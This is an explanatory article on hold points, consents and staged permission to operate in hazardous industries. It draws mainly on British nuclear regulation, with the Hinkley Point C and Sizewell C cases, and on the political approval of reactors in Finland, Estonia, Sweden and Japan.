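# Hold points, consents and staged permission to operate in hazardous industries

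## What hold points and staged permission are

In some industries, a company must submit evidence to a public authority and wait for an answer before it may build, start, alter or restart a plant. It must do this at several points in the plant's life. Nuclear power stations, offshore oil and gas platforms and large chemical works all operate under such rules, and some proposals would extend them to developers of advanced AI models.

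British regulators call this arrangement a permissioning regime. *Permissioning and licensing*, a guidance page from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes it as one in which certain work can start or continue only when the regulator grants a licence, gives its consent or accepts a safety case. A gate is any point at which a company needs permission, whatever its legal form. A hold point is a gate within a project that the company may not pass until the regulator releases it. *Functions and Processes of the Regulatory Body for Safety*, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), uses "hold point" a little more loosely, for any step at which the regulator requires additional information.

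### Asking first instead of paying afterwards

Most businesses need no such permission. A haulage firm must pay compensation, and perhaps a fine, if its lorry injures someone, so it has a reason to maintain its brakes. The economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, asked when this incentive is enough and when the state should regulate safety directly. He named four deciding factors: whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

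An owner that couldn't pay for all the damage from an accident has less incentive to prevent it. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that does £50 billion of damage, and its owner is worth £5 billion. The expected damage is £5 million a year, but the owner can lose no more than it has, so its own expected loss is £500,000 a year. A safety measure that removed the risk for £2 million a year would cost the owner more than it saved them, even though it would prevent £5 million a year in expected damage.

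This reasoning seems to fit small firms better than the companies that run reactors and refineries, which are often large and insured, but a company's wealth matters less where money cannot repair the damage. The European Union's directive on offshore safety refers to "devastating and irreversible consequences" for the sea and coast. HSE reserves permissioning for activities of significant hazard, risk or public concern, and its examples are several deaths from one event or linked events, and widespread harm to health. Such accidents are also rare, so a careless operator may run for decades without having one or facing a lawsuit that would make it change.

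Regulation has a weakness too, because regulators usually know less about a plant than the people who run it. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a theoretical companion paper, Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, and that using both is generally better. Hazardous industries use both, so an operator with every permission can still face claims after an accident.

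### The operator, the regulator and the safety case

The operator is the company legally responsible for the plant. It is often called the licensee in nuclear law and the duty holder in British offshore law. The regulator is the authority with the legal power to grant or refuse permission. The operator remains responsible for the plant after the regulator grants permission. Under the IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026), a draft guide for national regulators, an operator that meets every requirement still has the prime responsibility for safety, and keeps it even if its licence expires.

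The safety case stands between the two. It is the operator's documented argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough. In chemical law, the equivalent document is called a safety report. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, attaches 36 standard conditions to site licences, which its *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces. One requires safety cases for every phase from design to decommissioning. Another requires the safety case to identify the limits within which staff must run the plant, so the document governs daily work long after permission is granted.

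Inspectors check only part of the operator's evidence. Under the internal procedure in ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023), staff first confirm that the request needs a decision, then decide how much work it deserves, given the hazard, the novelty of the proposal and the operator's record. They examine a sample of the evidence, weighted towards the larger risks, and propose a decision, which colleagues challenge before ONR issues it. A permission therefore means only that inspectors found the evidence they sampled adequate.

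Operators do much of the checking themselves. Each British nuclear licensee must have a safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of its operations, and must tell ONR if it intends to reject the committee's advice.

A regulator's decision can be an acceptance or a consent. Acceptance is the regulator's finding that a safety case meets the law, and an offshore installation in British waters may not operate without it. It covers the plan as written, which the operator still has to carry out. Consent is formal written permission for one named step. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can modify or withdraw a consent.

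### A licence and permission for one step

A licence determines who may run what, and where. It makes an otherwise unlawful activity lawful, but the holder may not be able to do much yet.

Sizewell C, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast of England, shows the difference. In 2022 the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of the land, neither of which concerned the engineering of the reactors, stopped ONR from licensing the company behind the station. Once the company had resolved both matters, it received its licence to install and operate the station. ONR (2024) stated that the licence did not permit nuclear-related construction to start. Its immediate effect was to put the company under ONR's powers, so that ONR could require it to ask permission before that construction began and again before later stages of building and testing. The same holds for any new British reactor,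 according to ONR's *Licensing of new reactors*.

Countries use different names for these permissions, so it is more useful to compare them by what the holder may do once they are issued. The IAEA lists permits, agreements, consents and approvals among the forms that licensing can take. The older American process for licensing nuclear plants required a construction permit to build a plant and a separate operating licence to run it.

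### Four strengths of gate

Gates also differ in what the operator has to wait for. From weakest to strongest, with an example of each:

- *Notify and proceed.* A British nuclear operator that changes the buildings or plant on its site must send ONR an amended site plan at once, and that condition does not make it wait for a reply (a separate condition on modifications may).
- *Proceed unless the regulator objects.* A US pipeline operator that wants to depart from certain prescribed methods must give 90 days' notice, under eCFR's *How to notify PHMSA* (2019), a federal rule named for the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, and may go ahead on day 91 unless the agency writes to object or to ask for more time or information.
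- *Submit and wait for the regulator's conclusions.* The operator of a new British chemical site that needs a safety report may not start construction until it has received the regulator's conclusions on that report, under *Requirements relating to the preparation of safety reports*, a provision of the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH).
- *Wait for positive consent.* Where ONR so specifies, a nuclear plant that has shut down for scheduled maintenance may not start up again until ONR consents.

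The difference matters in practice when a regulator does not respond. If the American pipeline agency stays silent for 90 days, the operator may proceed, so a staff shortage at the agency can let a weak proposal through. The work stops if a British chemical or nuclear regulator does not respond, and the operator bears the cost of the delay.

The chemical rule is still weaker than a consent requirement. It requires the operator to wait for the regulator's conclusions on the report, but does not require those conclusions to be favourable. If the regulator finds the report inadequate, it must use a separate power to prohibit operation. Where the law requires consent, the operator cannot proceed until the regulator agrees in writing.

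### The gates in a plant's life

The IAEA divides the life of a nuclear installation into siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. The stages can overlap, and each may contain several hold points. Platforms and chemical works go through a broadly similar sequence.

The regulator first considers whether the site is suitable and whether the applicant has the money, staff and competence for what follows. Companies and regulators often talk before any application, which brings problems out early but doesn't authorise anything. Construction comes next. One reason to stop at intervals during this stage is that an inspector can't look at a joint once concrete covers it.

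Commissioning means bringing the finished plant into working order and checking that it behaves as its designers assumed. The first stage of commissioning a reactor uses no nuclear material. Engineers test individual components, then whole systems, and measure how much the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) leaks under pressure. A failure at this stage causes delay and expense but releases no radiation.

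The operator then introduces the hazard, which is the dangerous substances at a chemical works or the fuel at a reactor. The IAEA's draft recommends that nuclear testing should normally need a separate authorisation, because it brings radioactive material into the plant. Before approving a major step, the regulator should have finished reviewing the plant as built, the results of earlier tests, staff training and the emergency arrangements.

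Fuel loading means placing uranium fuel in the reactor's core. Fresh fuel is only weakly radioactive, and materials that absorb neutrons keep a chain reaction from sustaining itself. At criticality, the chain reaction does sustain itself, because each atom that splits releases neutrons that split, on average, exactly one more. The multiplication factor, *k*, is then equal to 1. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Criticality is a normal condition rather than an emergency, since every reactor running steadily is critical. A reactor can also be critical while producing almost no heat.

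Percentage of full power is the heat a reactor is producing as a share of the most its licence allows. A reactor rated at 3,000 megawatts of heat produces 150 megawatts at 5 percent. The power level matters for safety because the radioactive fragments of split atoms keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. Just after shutdown from a long run at full power, this residual heat is about 6 or 7 percent of the earlier output, or about 200 megawatts in this example, and the cooling system has to remove it. After a short run at 5 percent, there is far less heat to remove. Operators therefore raise power in steps and test at each one, so that a mistake found early is likely to do less harm.

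Full operation requires another review of the evidence. In Britain, the operator must first consider a report on the tests and a safety case that covers every change since construction began. Few large plants are built exactly as designed, so the original safety case may no longer describe the actual plant.

Later changes raise the same problem. British nuclear licences define a modification widely enough to include repairs, replacements and alterations to the safety case. No regulator could review all of these, so the operator sorts changes by their importance to safety, and under the IAEA's draft the significant ones go to the regulator for approval. An operator can avoid this approval by labelling a serious change as minor, so the draft directs regulators to inspect the sorting regularly.

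A restart can be a gate too. Under the draft, the operator should demonstrate after refuelling, major maintenance or a long shutdown that the plant can still run within its licence, and each country decides whether the regulator must approve the restart. British conditions are stricter when ONR ordered the shutdown, because the plant then always needs ONR's consent to restart.

The last stage is permission to continue operating. Some countries grant licences for a fixed term (the IAEA gives 10 and 40 years as examples), while others grant them indefinitely. In many countries the operator also carries out a periodic safety review, a full re-examination of the plant, about every ten years. The review can form part of the renewal when a licence expires. Under an indefinite licence, it is the main occasion for reconsidering whether an ageing plant should continue operating.

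### How the regimes developed

Britain's nuclear regime still rests on the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. ONR describes the Act, together with the site licence and its conditions, as the principal legal basis for regulating nuclear safety on licensed sites. The chemical and offshore regimes owe more to particular disasters. European law on major chemical hazards is commonly named after Seveso, an Italian town contaminated by a release from a chemical plant, and Britain introduced offshore safety cases after the destruction of the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999* already required British chemical operators to submit a safety report before starting construction.

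Permissioning regimes existed before there was a general policy on when to use them. In 2000 a discussion document on regulating higher hazards drew calls for clearer reasons for imposing such regimes. The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, responded with a draft policy statement for public consultation, as NEI Magazine reported.

The 2010 Gulf of Mexico accident prompted a review of offshore safety policy in Europe and then an EU directive. Britain followed in 2015 with new safety case regulations, which replaced the 2005 ones for oil and gas operations in most offshore waters, according to Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation's *Control of Major Accidents*.

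The IAEA's 2026 draft guidance would supersede its *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2010). The draft includes an appendix on small modular reactors, which manufacturers can partly build and test in a factory. Factory testing complicates a sequence of approvals designed around a single site. Under the draft, regulators should assess whether factory test results remain valid once the equipment is installed where it will operate.

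## Choosing, setting and releasing a hold point

Building a nuclear power station involves many thousands of tasks. It would be impractical for a regulator to stop work before each one, so somebody has to choose which tasks need permission to start. British nuclear practice is a good example because ONR publishes its instructions to inspectors and the reports behind many of its decisions.

### Where to put a gate

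The obvious place for a hold point is just before a hazard appears. At a reactor, this is before nuclear fuel arrives and again before criticality. A hold point is also useful before a step that is very hard to undo, such as setting the reactor vessel in place, because an inspector who finds a fault afterwards can do little about it. It can also come before a design choice becomes too expensive to change, which may be years before the plant contains anything radioactive.

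ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a guide for applicants, lists the usual hold points: the first structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety, the commissioning work that includes bringing fuel to the site, the start of operation (first criticality, for a reactor) and significant later changes.

ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), the guidance its inspectors work from, gives two reasons for controlling construction, including concrete work, even though it may pose no immediate nuclear hazard. The first is to stop the licensee foreclosing options, which means building in a way that rules out a safer design later. The second is to prevent "reverse" risk arguments, in which a company cites the high cost of altering a finished plant as its reason for leaving a risk in place.

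Suppose, for example, that a plant is worth 10 to society once it runs, costs 8 to build, and carries an expected harm of 3 from accidents. One design change would remove the harm, and it costs 0.2 while the design is still on paper but 4 once the plant is built.

| | Decision before building | Decision after building |
|---|---|---|
| Plant without the fix | 10 − 8 − 3 = −1 | 10 − 3 = +7 |
| Plant with the fix | 10 − 8 − 0.2 = +1.8 | 10 − 4 = +6 |

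Before construction, the plant without the fix is worth −1, so the regulator should refuse it. After construction, the 8 spent on building it can't be recovered. The same plant, just as dangerous, is now worth +7 if it runs, so the regulator should permit it. The fix is no longer worth adding, because it costs 4 and avoids a harm of only 3. Each decision after construction is sensible on its own terms, but society ends up 1 worse off than if nobody had built the plant, and it could have had a plant worth 1.8.

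A company may deliberately bring about that outcome. If it would pay for none of the harm, it gains 2 by building without the fix and 1.8 by building with it. A company that expects the regulator to look only at the finished plant will therefore leave the fix out. With an early gate, the company gains 1.8 if it includes the fix and nothing if it doesn't, so it includes the fix.

Real decisions are more complicated than this example. British safety law requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Since 4 is not grossly more than 3, ONR could probably still insist on the fix, though it would struggle if the fix cost 40. A regulator could also threaten to refuse the finished plant, as some governments have done, but a company that has spent 8 may doubt that anyone will refuse a plant worth 7. The example also assumes that someone can see the harm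 in the drawings. Some faults show up only when engineers test the real plant, so an early gate can't replace the later ones.

### Licence conditions 19 to 22

Four of the 36 standard licence conditions cover building and changing a plant. Condition 19 deals with constructing or installing new plant, condition 20 with design changes during construction, condition 21 with commissioning, and condition 22 with modifications and experiments on existing plant.

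ONR's inspection guide *LC19* (2021) sets out a common pattern as it applies to construction. The licensee must make and carry out adequate arrangements for controlling the work. It must divide the work into stages where appropriate and document why the work is safe. ONR may then specify stages that cannot begin without its consent. It may also order construction to halt, and the licensee then needs ONR's consent to resume.

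Condition 19 has the fairly narrow purpose of keeping the plant as built the same as the plant in the safety case. Design changes made during construction fall under condition 20. ONR's *LC20* (2021) allows such a change to go ahead before its justification is complete, because there is no nuclear risk until radioactive material arrives. The licensee must track the missing work and complete it before introducing any radiological hazard.

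ONR expects the licensee to sort these changes by their importance to safety, assuming the worst that could happen if a change were badly conceived or carried out, however unlikely that seems. Companies that allow for likelihood frequently choose lower categories, and their estimate of likelihood could itself be one of the errors in a badly conceived change.

Condition 21 applies the staged pattern to testing. ONR's *LC21* (2021) asks for tests that challenge the plant progressively, up to its full design specification. The licensee should also identify the safety features that it cannot demonstrate without radioactive material, because the evidence for those features will be incomplete when the first fuel arrives. If ONR notifies the licensee that it wants to see the safety case for operation, the licensee may not operate the plant until ONR consents.

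### Primary and derived powers

The licence conditions give ONR six powers by name, which it calls primary powers:

- *Specification* names a stage or document that needs ONR's permission.
- *Approval* fixes an arrangement, which the licensee then cannot alter unless ONR approves the alteration.
- *Consent* allows a named step, such as pouring the concrete under a reactor or restarting one after a maintenance shutdown.
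- *Direction* orders the licensee to do something or to stop.
- *Agreement* accepts a course of action that a few conditions allow only if ONR agrees, such as a longer interval between maintenance checks.
- *Notification* tells the licensee that a requirement now applies to it, such as the duty to submit a safety case before operating.

These powers extend beyond engineering. For example, ONR (2026) assessed a request from the company building the Hinkley Point C power station to amend the terms of reference of its nuclear safety committee, a change that needed ONR's approval. Failing to comply with a primary power is an offence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965.

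Primary powers are also rigid, and ONR regards them as often unnecessary for controlling a particular activity. It can instead use a derived power, which the licensee grants by writing into its own arrangements that certain work will wait for ONR. A derived power has no statutory basis. It usually takes the form of an agreement, which is also the name of a primary power, but it can never take the form of an approval, a consent or a direction.

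A derived hold point relies on a power that the company gives its regulator and the law does not. ONR can still use its primary powers, so a company that ignored a derived hold point could soon face a statutory one. It might also have broken the law already, because condition 19 obliges a licensee to carry out its arrangements as well as write them. Derived hold points are weaker in their timing, because ONR has to decide how to respond after the work has begun, whereas a company that starts work without a required consent commits an offence at once.

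ONR can release the least formal derived hold points by email, by letter or in the minutes of a meeting, as long as it records its reasons. It calls this route enhanced implementation, management and control. It can also take a safety case "for information only", which leaves the licensee free to proceed. The choice among these options depends partly on the hazard, the safety margins, the novelty of the work, the company's record and how far the case relies on people acting correctly.

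### From schedule to written permission

Long before applying, the licensee draws up a schedule of the hold points it expects across the site. The schedule names the person accountable for each activity and lists the documents ONR will receive and the target dates. The licensee can propose regulatory hold points, and ONR considers which to adopt.

The licensee and ONR then agree what each gate covers, what criteria must be met to open it and how ONR will release it. A useful criterion names evidence that either exists or doesn't. For example, anyone with the test certificate can check that "the crane has passed its load test", but people could argue on the day about whether "the building is ready".

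Next, the company completes its own review. ONR expects to receive a safety case only after the company's final internal committee has cleared it. The construction programme must allow time for ONR's assessment on top of the internal review, and a company that runs late is not supposed to catch up by cutting ONR's time. ONR typically advises companies to allow three months for its assessment, although the period depends on the scope, timing and quality of the submission.

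Specialist inspectors assess the evidence and may visit the site to see whether staff and equipment are ready. The lead inspector sets out the decision and its reasons in a project assessment report, which ONR publishes for major steps. The permission is a licence instrument, a formal letter that identifies the condition ONR is using and the activity ONR is allowing. An independent inspector checks the letter for errors as small as a wrong document reference, because a mistake could make it unclear what ONR has permitted.

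ONR has an extra procedure for exceptional cases, such as a decision that temporarily raises risk to remove a larger one, or a decision that the licensee is likely to challenge. The decision maker sends the unsigned report to another senior inspector and an independent inspector. The two inspectors normally have five working days to reply in writing, and they may not compare views until both have answered, which is meant to prevent "group-think". ONR goes ahead only if each of them supports the decision. If they cannot agree, the director responsible may convene a panel.

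### Sizewell C: a licence without construction

A site licence comes before nearly all of this. The licence for Sizewell C came into force on 7 May 2024, but nuclear construction still needed separate permission. The licence was the first for a new nuclear power project since Hinkley Point C's in 2012, according to Sizewell C (2024).

Under the ONR licensing guide, a company can get a licence before it has a pre-construction safety report, which is the safety case for building the plant, so construction has to wait. To get the licence, the company must show that the site is suitable and that its organisation can manage nuclear safety there. When it applies, it must have fully developed arrangements for only eight of the 36 licence conditions, including those on training, safety documentation and the safety committee. It must have others ready by the time ONR grants the licence, and the rest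 before the activities they govern. ONR may also ask the applicant for a period of "shadow working", in which staff behave as though the licence were already in force so that inspectors can see whether the arrangements work.

ONR prefers to grant licences early, because the company then develops its safety case and procedures under ONR's powers. The licence must be in force before nuclear construction starts, which usually means the first structural concrete for a building such as the reactor building. The company can clear the ground and construct non-nuclear buildings before it has the licence, and HSE regulates the workers' safety until ONR grants it.

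If ONR refuses an application, the applicant has no statutory right of appeal. It can ask ONR to review how it reached the decision, seek judicial review, or correct the shortfalls and apply again.

### Hinkley Point C from first concrete to reactor vessels

Hinkley Point C, in Somerset, has passed many more gates. The licensee is NNB Generation Company, a subsidiary of the energy group EDF, and the station will have two EPR reactors. ONR licensed the site in November 2012. In March 2017 it consented to the first nuclear safety concrete, for underground galleries that will carry pipes and cables. That consent did not cover all the construction that would follow (ONR, 2017).

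ONR cleared the pumping station, which will supply seawater for cooling, under a derived power. It specified the hold point in December 2016 under the company's own arrangements, and the company asked for agreement in May 2018. The building is in safety class 1, so ONR evidently does not reserve derived powers for minor structures.

ONR returned to a primary power for the concrete of unit 1's nuclear island, giving consent under condition 19(4) (ONR, 2018). World Nuclear News' *Consent granted for Hinkley nuclear island concrete* describes a single base slab beneath the reactor building, the fuel building and four blocks of electrical and safety equipment. This illustrates the foreclosure problem, because those buildings could hardly be moved once the slab had set.

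The next stage was bulk installation, the fitting of pipes, cables and ventilation in the nuclear island. ONR agreed to its start on 25 November 2021, according to its *Site Report* for that quarter. ONR again used a derived power, since its *Reports related to decision to grant licence* lists the hold point as one specified under the company's arrangements. The work would take three years and involve up to 4,000 people at its peak, according to ONR's *Permission granted for next construction phase at Hinkley Point C* (2022). Inspectors examined the company's organisation, the design and safety case, compliance with the licence, workplace and fire safety, and security.

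The organisation was the main worry. Four contractors had formed a new alliance to do the work, many of the workers were new to the industry, and a similar phase had gone badly at Flamanville, an EPR project in France. ONR still had concerns, according to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of its assessment. The company's plans for developing its organisation had not been properly tested, there had been shortfalls in how it monitored health and fire safety, and manufacturing problems might leave some equipment unfit for use on arrival.

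ONR released the hold point anyway. It reasoned that the first six months would mostly involve fitting pipe supports, cable trays and ducting, which left time to improve confidence in the manufacturing before more important equipment was installed. That seems reasonable, and some of the missing evidence could not have existed yet, because an organisation cannot fully show that it can manage 4,000 people until it does so. But the approach relies on inspectors returning to their doubts while the work continues, when stopping it would cost far more than it would have at the hold point.

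#### The unit 1 reactor vessel

The reactor vessel is the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. At Hinkley Point C it is about 13 metres long and weighs almost 500 tonnes. The safety case relies on strong evidence that the vessel will not fail, rather than providing for a failure, because nobody can show that the consequences would be tolerable. Much of that evidence comes from the factory.

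ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025), the project assessment report on installing unit 1's vessel, explains why ONR chose a statutory gate. Moving the vessel could injure workers or damage equipment, but ONR would probably not have used a licence instrument for those risks alone. It was more concerned about unfinished evidence on the vessel's strength, earlier quality shortfalls at the French factory, and irregular manufacturing records at Japan Steel Works, which had made some forgings for nuclear use. ONR also wanted to make the basis for its confidence public, and formal consent came with a published report.

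In April 2023, the company's hold point panel considered what the project must achieve before the hold point could be released. The company's nuclear safety committee gave advice in June, and ONR specified the hold point in July. The final list had 26 expectations under eleven themes, including the safety case, security and the design of the lifting equipment. The panel examined the evidence at two meetings in July and August 2024. The internal nuclear regulator, a team within the company that checks the project, added three actions. The safety committee then discussed the hold point for 90 minutes in September, and all its members supported release.

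The company applied to ONR in October 2024 with 12 actions still open, all due to be completed before the vessel left its store. ONR planned to issue its consent about a week before the move, so that it could first confirm progress on those actions. The vessel was installed in November, the first such installation in Britain for more than 30 years, according to ONR's *Major permissioning milestone reached at Hinkley Point C* (2024).

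The gate took about 16 months from the specification, but only weeks from the application. ONR's structural specialists had written their report in September, before the application arrived. Neither figure measures the delay the gate caused, because the company was preparing the site and the lifting equipment over the same period.

#### The unit 2 reactor vessel

For unit 2's vessel, ONR used what it calls flexible permissioning, which rests on derived powers. ONR's *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation* (2026), published that June, cites confidence gained from unit 1 and describes the process as much quicker, but gives no figures. ONR relied on a single readiness inspection in May. ONR's summary of the inspection, *Hinkley Point C* (2026), records no shortfalls. The inspector gave advice on four sensitive tasks in the lifting plan, and the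 company made improvements during the visit.

ONR did not require the company to finish its preparations before giving permission. It relied on the company's own hold point process, including the internal regulator, to stop the lift if something was missing. This saves effort on a repeated job, but it makes the company the last check before the vessel moves. Experience with unit 1 is also better evidence about the lift than about the steel, because each vessel has its own forgings and factory records.

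### How gates go wrong

A hold point with unclear release criteria can stop work for no good reason, or fail to stop it when it should. Even clear criteria may be assigned to the wrong hold point, because people write them years in advance. When ONR reviewed the EPR design before construction, it recorded findings for the eventual builder to resolve, 64 of which were due to be closed by the time unit 1's reactor vessel was installed. ONR later agreed to postpone 15 of them because they concerned work that would happen only after installation.

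The company had also listed 20 open points on the vessel itself when it left the factory in 2022, and six were still open when ONR consented to its installation. ONR accepted this because the remaining work was mainly confirmatory and the company would finish it before hot functional testing, when engineers heat and pressurise the reactor's systems.

Those decisions look sound, but a company that is simply behind schedule will make the same kind of request. If items can always move to the next gate, unfinished work builds up at the last gate, where pressure to start the plant is greatest. Condition 20 guards against this for design changes by setting a firm limit, the arrival of a radiological hazard.

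Setting too many hold points causes problems too, because each one needs evidence, committee time and specialist inspectors. ONR warns that classifying minor changes too highly draws attention away from the changes that matter. Regulators also face political pressure to move faster. World Nuclear News reported in *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) that ONR and the Environment Agency had told ministers in September 2026 how they would speed up licensing.

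Companies can also avoid gates by splitting a large change into several small ones, each in a category too low to need permission. The ONR guidance therefore suggests that inspectors occasionally sample low-category work on large projects. Early preparatory work needs particular care because it may carry little risk itself but still rule out a safer design.

The hardest problem to avoid is the regulator becoming involved in the company's drafts. Early contact is useful because inspectors can advise before options are foreclosed and while changes are cheap. But inspectors who comment on drafts may disrupt the company's own review and lose some of their independence, since they may later have to judge a document they helped to write. The company may also come to believe that ONR has accepted an unfinished proposal.

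ONR handles this by encouraging early meetings with agreed purposes, where inspectors can explain what the regulator expects, and by being wary of draft submissions. Inspectors may take a nearly final draft when time is short, but they should give no formal feedback on it until the company submits the finished version. For unit 1's vessel, ONR also sent observers to the August panel meeting and the safety committee. The observers could see how hard the company's reviewers pressed the project team, and ONR later cited their accounts in its reasons for granting consent.

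## Getting political consent before a reactor is licensed

ONR had to decide at each gate whether the next step at Hinkley Point C was safe enough, but it had no authority to decide whether Britain should have the power station. In many countries, ministers, a parliament, a local council or the voters make that decision.

A regulator checks a plant against a safety standard, and a company that falls short can usually fix the fault and try again. A parliament may refuse a reactor that every engineer considers safe, because it compares the plant with other things the country could do, such as building wind farms or importing electricity. More evidence won't always settle the matter, since two well-informed people can disagree about whether a large supply of low-carbon power justifies a small risk of contamination. It makes sense to leave that choice to politicians whom voters can remove, but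 technical questions, such as whether a weld is strong enough, are much less suited to a majority vote.

The order of the political and licensing decisions also matters. Finland makes the political decision first, whereas Austria held a referendum on its Zwentendorf plant only after building it, and voters rejected the plant.

### Finland's decision-in-principle

The purpose of Finland's *Nuclear Energy Act* (1987) is to keep nuclear energy "in line with the overall good of society". Its main political gate is the decision-in-principle, a government ruling that a proposed nuclear facility would serve that good. A company cannot get a construction licence for a reactor without one. A new Act will change the procedure in 2027, but under the 1987 Act it runs as follows:

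1. The company applies to the government. According to *Before construction of nuclear facility*, a guidance page from the Finnish nuclear safety authority, STUK, the application may offer several possible sites and several types of plant.
2. STUK makes a preliminary safety assessment. It looks for any reason why the plant could not meet Finnish requirements, which is a much lighter task than reviewing a finished design.
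3. The host municipality states whether it supports the project. If it does not, the government cannot approve it.
4. The government judges whether the plant is in society's overall interest, considering the need for electricity, the site, the environment, and the plans for fuel and waste.
5. Parliament either reverses a favourable decision or leaves it in force exactly as it stands.

The power company Teollisuuden Voima (TVO) applied in April 2008 to build a fourth reactor at Olkiluoto, on Finland's west coast. TVO proposed a light water reactor with a thermal output of at most 4,600 megawatts, according to the *Government decision-in-principle of 6 May 2010 on the application of Teollisuuden Voima* (2010). The proposal left most of the engineering open, but the government still took two years to decide. Its ruling also dealt with accident liability and safeguards against the spread of nuclear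 weapons.

Parliament cannot amend the decision, so its members cannot bargain over the reactor's design, move it to another constituency, or add a condition that would make an unattractive project acceptable. A member with one serious objection must either accept the plant anyway or vote against it.

### What Parliament decided

In 1993 Finland's parliament overturned the government's approval of the country's fifth reactor. In 2002 it narrowly approved a new application, which became Olkiluoto 3. In 2010 it approved two more reactors by wider margins, TVO's Olkiluoto 4 and one for a new company, Fennovoima.

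The government refused a third application that year before it reached Parliament. The energy company Fortum had applied to build a third reactor at Loviisa, a plan it called "undeniably the best choice for the whole Finnish society", as Electricity Forum's *Finland approves two new nuclear plants* reported. Unlike a safety regulator, a government judging the overall good can properly refuse a sound plant because two others would generate enough electricity.

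Parliament's approval has often not led to construction. Of the three reactors it approved, only Olkiluoto 3 has been built, and it did not enter regular operation until 2023. In 2014 the government refused to give TVO more time to apply for a construction licence for Olkiluoto 4, and TVO dropped the plan the following year. Fennovoima's project also failed, after a second vote in Parliament.

### Parliament gives up its vote

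Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, passed a new Nuclear Energy Act on 17 June 2026 by 126 votes to 61, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The government will still make the decision-in-principle, but Parliament will receive it as a report. When the ministry published a draft, Helsinki Times' *Government to decide on nuclear projects under new law* described the change as the end of decades of parliamentary control. The economy ministry, rather than the full government, will decide on power plants with a thermal output of up to 50 megawatts, as World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation* explained.

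The decision becomes more general. The Economic Affairs Committee set out the details in its report on the bill, Eduskunta's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle ydinenergialaiksi ja siihen liittyviksi laeiksi* (2026). The government will no longer examine a particular site or technology closely at this stage, and STUK will assess both separately. The project's environmental impact assessment and the municipality's veto move to the construction licence stage. A company will need the municipality's support before the authorities can take up its application for that licence.

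A developer can therefore learn whether the government wants its project before paying for detailed studies. The municipality will know far more about the plant when it votes than it does under the 1987 Act. But it will vote later, after the developer has spent more and the national government has declared the project good for society, so it will find it harder to refuse.

The committee responded to the loss of the parliamentary vote by arguing that Parliament decides what is acceptable when it writes the Act. The Constitutional Law Committee found the new procedure compatible with the constitution. The Left Alliance disagreed, and in the debate recorded in Eduskunta's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till kärnenergilag* (2026), its member Minja Koskela argued that nobody should bypass Parliament when judging society's overall good, because Parliament represents the whole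 of society. Another opposition proposal, put to Eduskunta (2026), would have kept decisions on large reactors with Parliament and given decisions on small ones to the government.

The compromise has some appeal because a parliamentary vote on every small heating reactor would be slow and rather pointless after the first few, whereas a large station commits a country for most of a century. The 61 votes against the Act are weak evidence of how many members wanted to keep their vote on reactors, because the Act also omitted Finland's ban on nuclear explosives. The Social Democrat Juha Viitala told the chamber that the bill would have been acceptable if not for that omission.

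Finland is also reducing the number of technical hold points. Slant (2025), writing for STUK about the draft, welcomed having fewer mandatory control points and fewer matters needing STUK's approval, because STUK could then focus its attention where a situation required it. The committee cited an estimate that the number of requirements in STUK's regulations would fall by 70 to 80 percent.

Estonia, which has no reactors, did the opposite in the same month. Its parliament, the Riigikogu, amended a government bill so that a decision to build a nuclear plant will need approval from parliament as well as from the regulator and the government. World Nuclear News' *Estonia's Parliament passes new nuclear energy law* reported the vote as 63 to 10. A country choosing nuclear power for the first time has more reason to ask its parliament than one that already gets about a third of its electricity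 from reactors.

### Local vetoes in Sweden and Japan

Swedish law also gives the host municipality a veto. Under the Environmental Code, the government can permit a new nuclear facility only if the municipal council has endorsed it. The government can waive this requirement for nuclear waste stores of exceptional national importance, but not for reactors.

The best test of the veto so far was a waste project, the spent fuel repository at Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. SKB, the industry's waste company, applied to build it in 2011. The council did not vote until October 2020, when it had the safety regulator's findings and knew of a court's doubts about the copper canisters. It voted yes, and the government gave its permission in January 2022. The council therefore had much better information than a Finnish municipality has under the 1987 Act, but SKB faced nine years of uncertainty.

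A veto can also be worth money to the municipality that holds it. In 2009 SKB and the reactor owners agreed to fund up to 2 billion kronor of local development in Östhammar and Oskarshamn, the two candidate municipalities, with three-quarters going to the one that did not get the repository. This can be seen as fair payment for carrying a national burden or as buying consent, though the second interpretation is weaker because the larger share was to go to the municipality that was not chosen.

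In June 2026 the Swedish parliament voted to lift bans on nuclear facilities along several stretches of coast, effective 15 July, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2026). This may make reactors possible in municipalities that have never had to consider one.

In Japan, local consent rests mainly on custom, and no statute requires a governor's agreement before a reactor restarts. Operators sign safety agreements with the prefecture and the host town, in which they typically promise to consult them or obtain their agreement before major changes. By convention, operators also wait for local approval before restarting a reactor after a long shutdown. This resembles the derived powers that British licensees give ONR, except that a governor has no statutory power to use instead. Operators follow the convention because they need the prefecture's cooperation for decades, particularly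 on evacuation plans.

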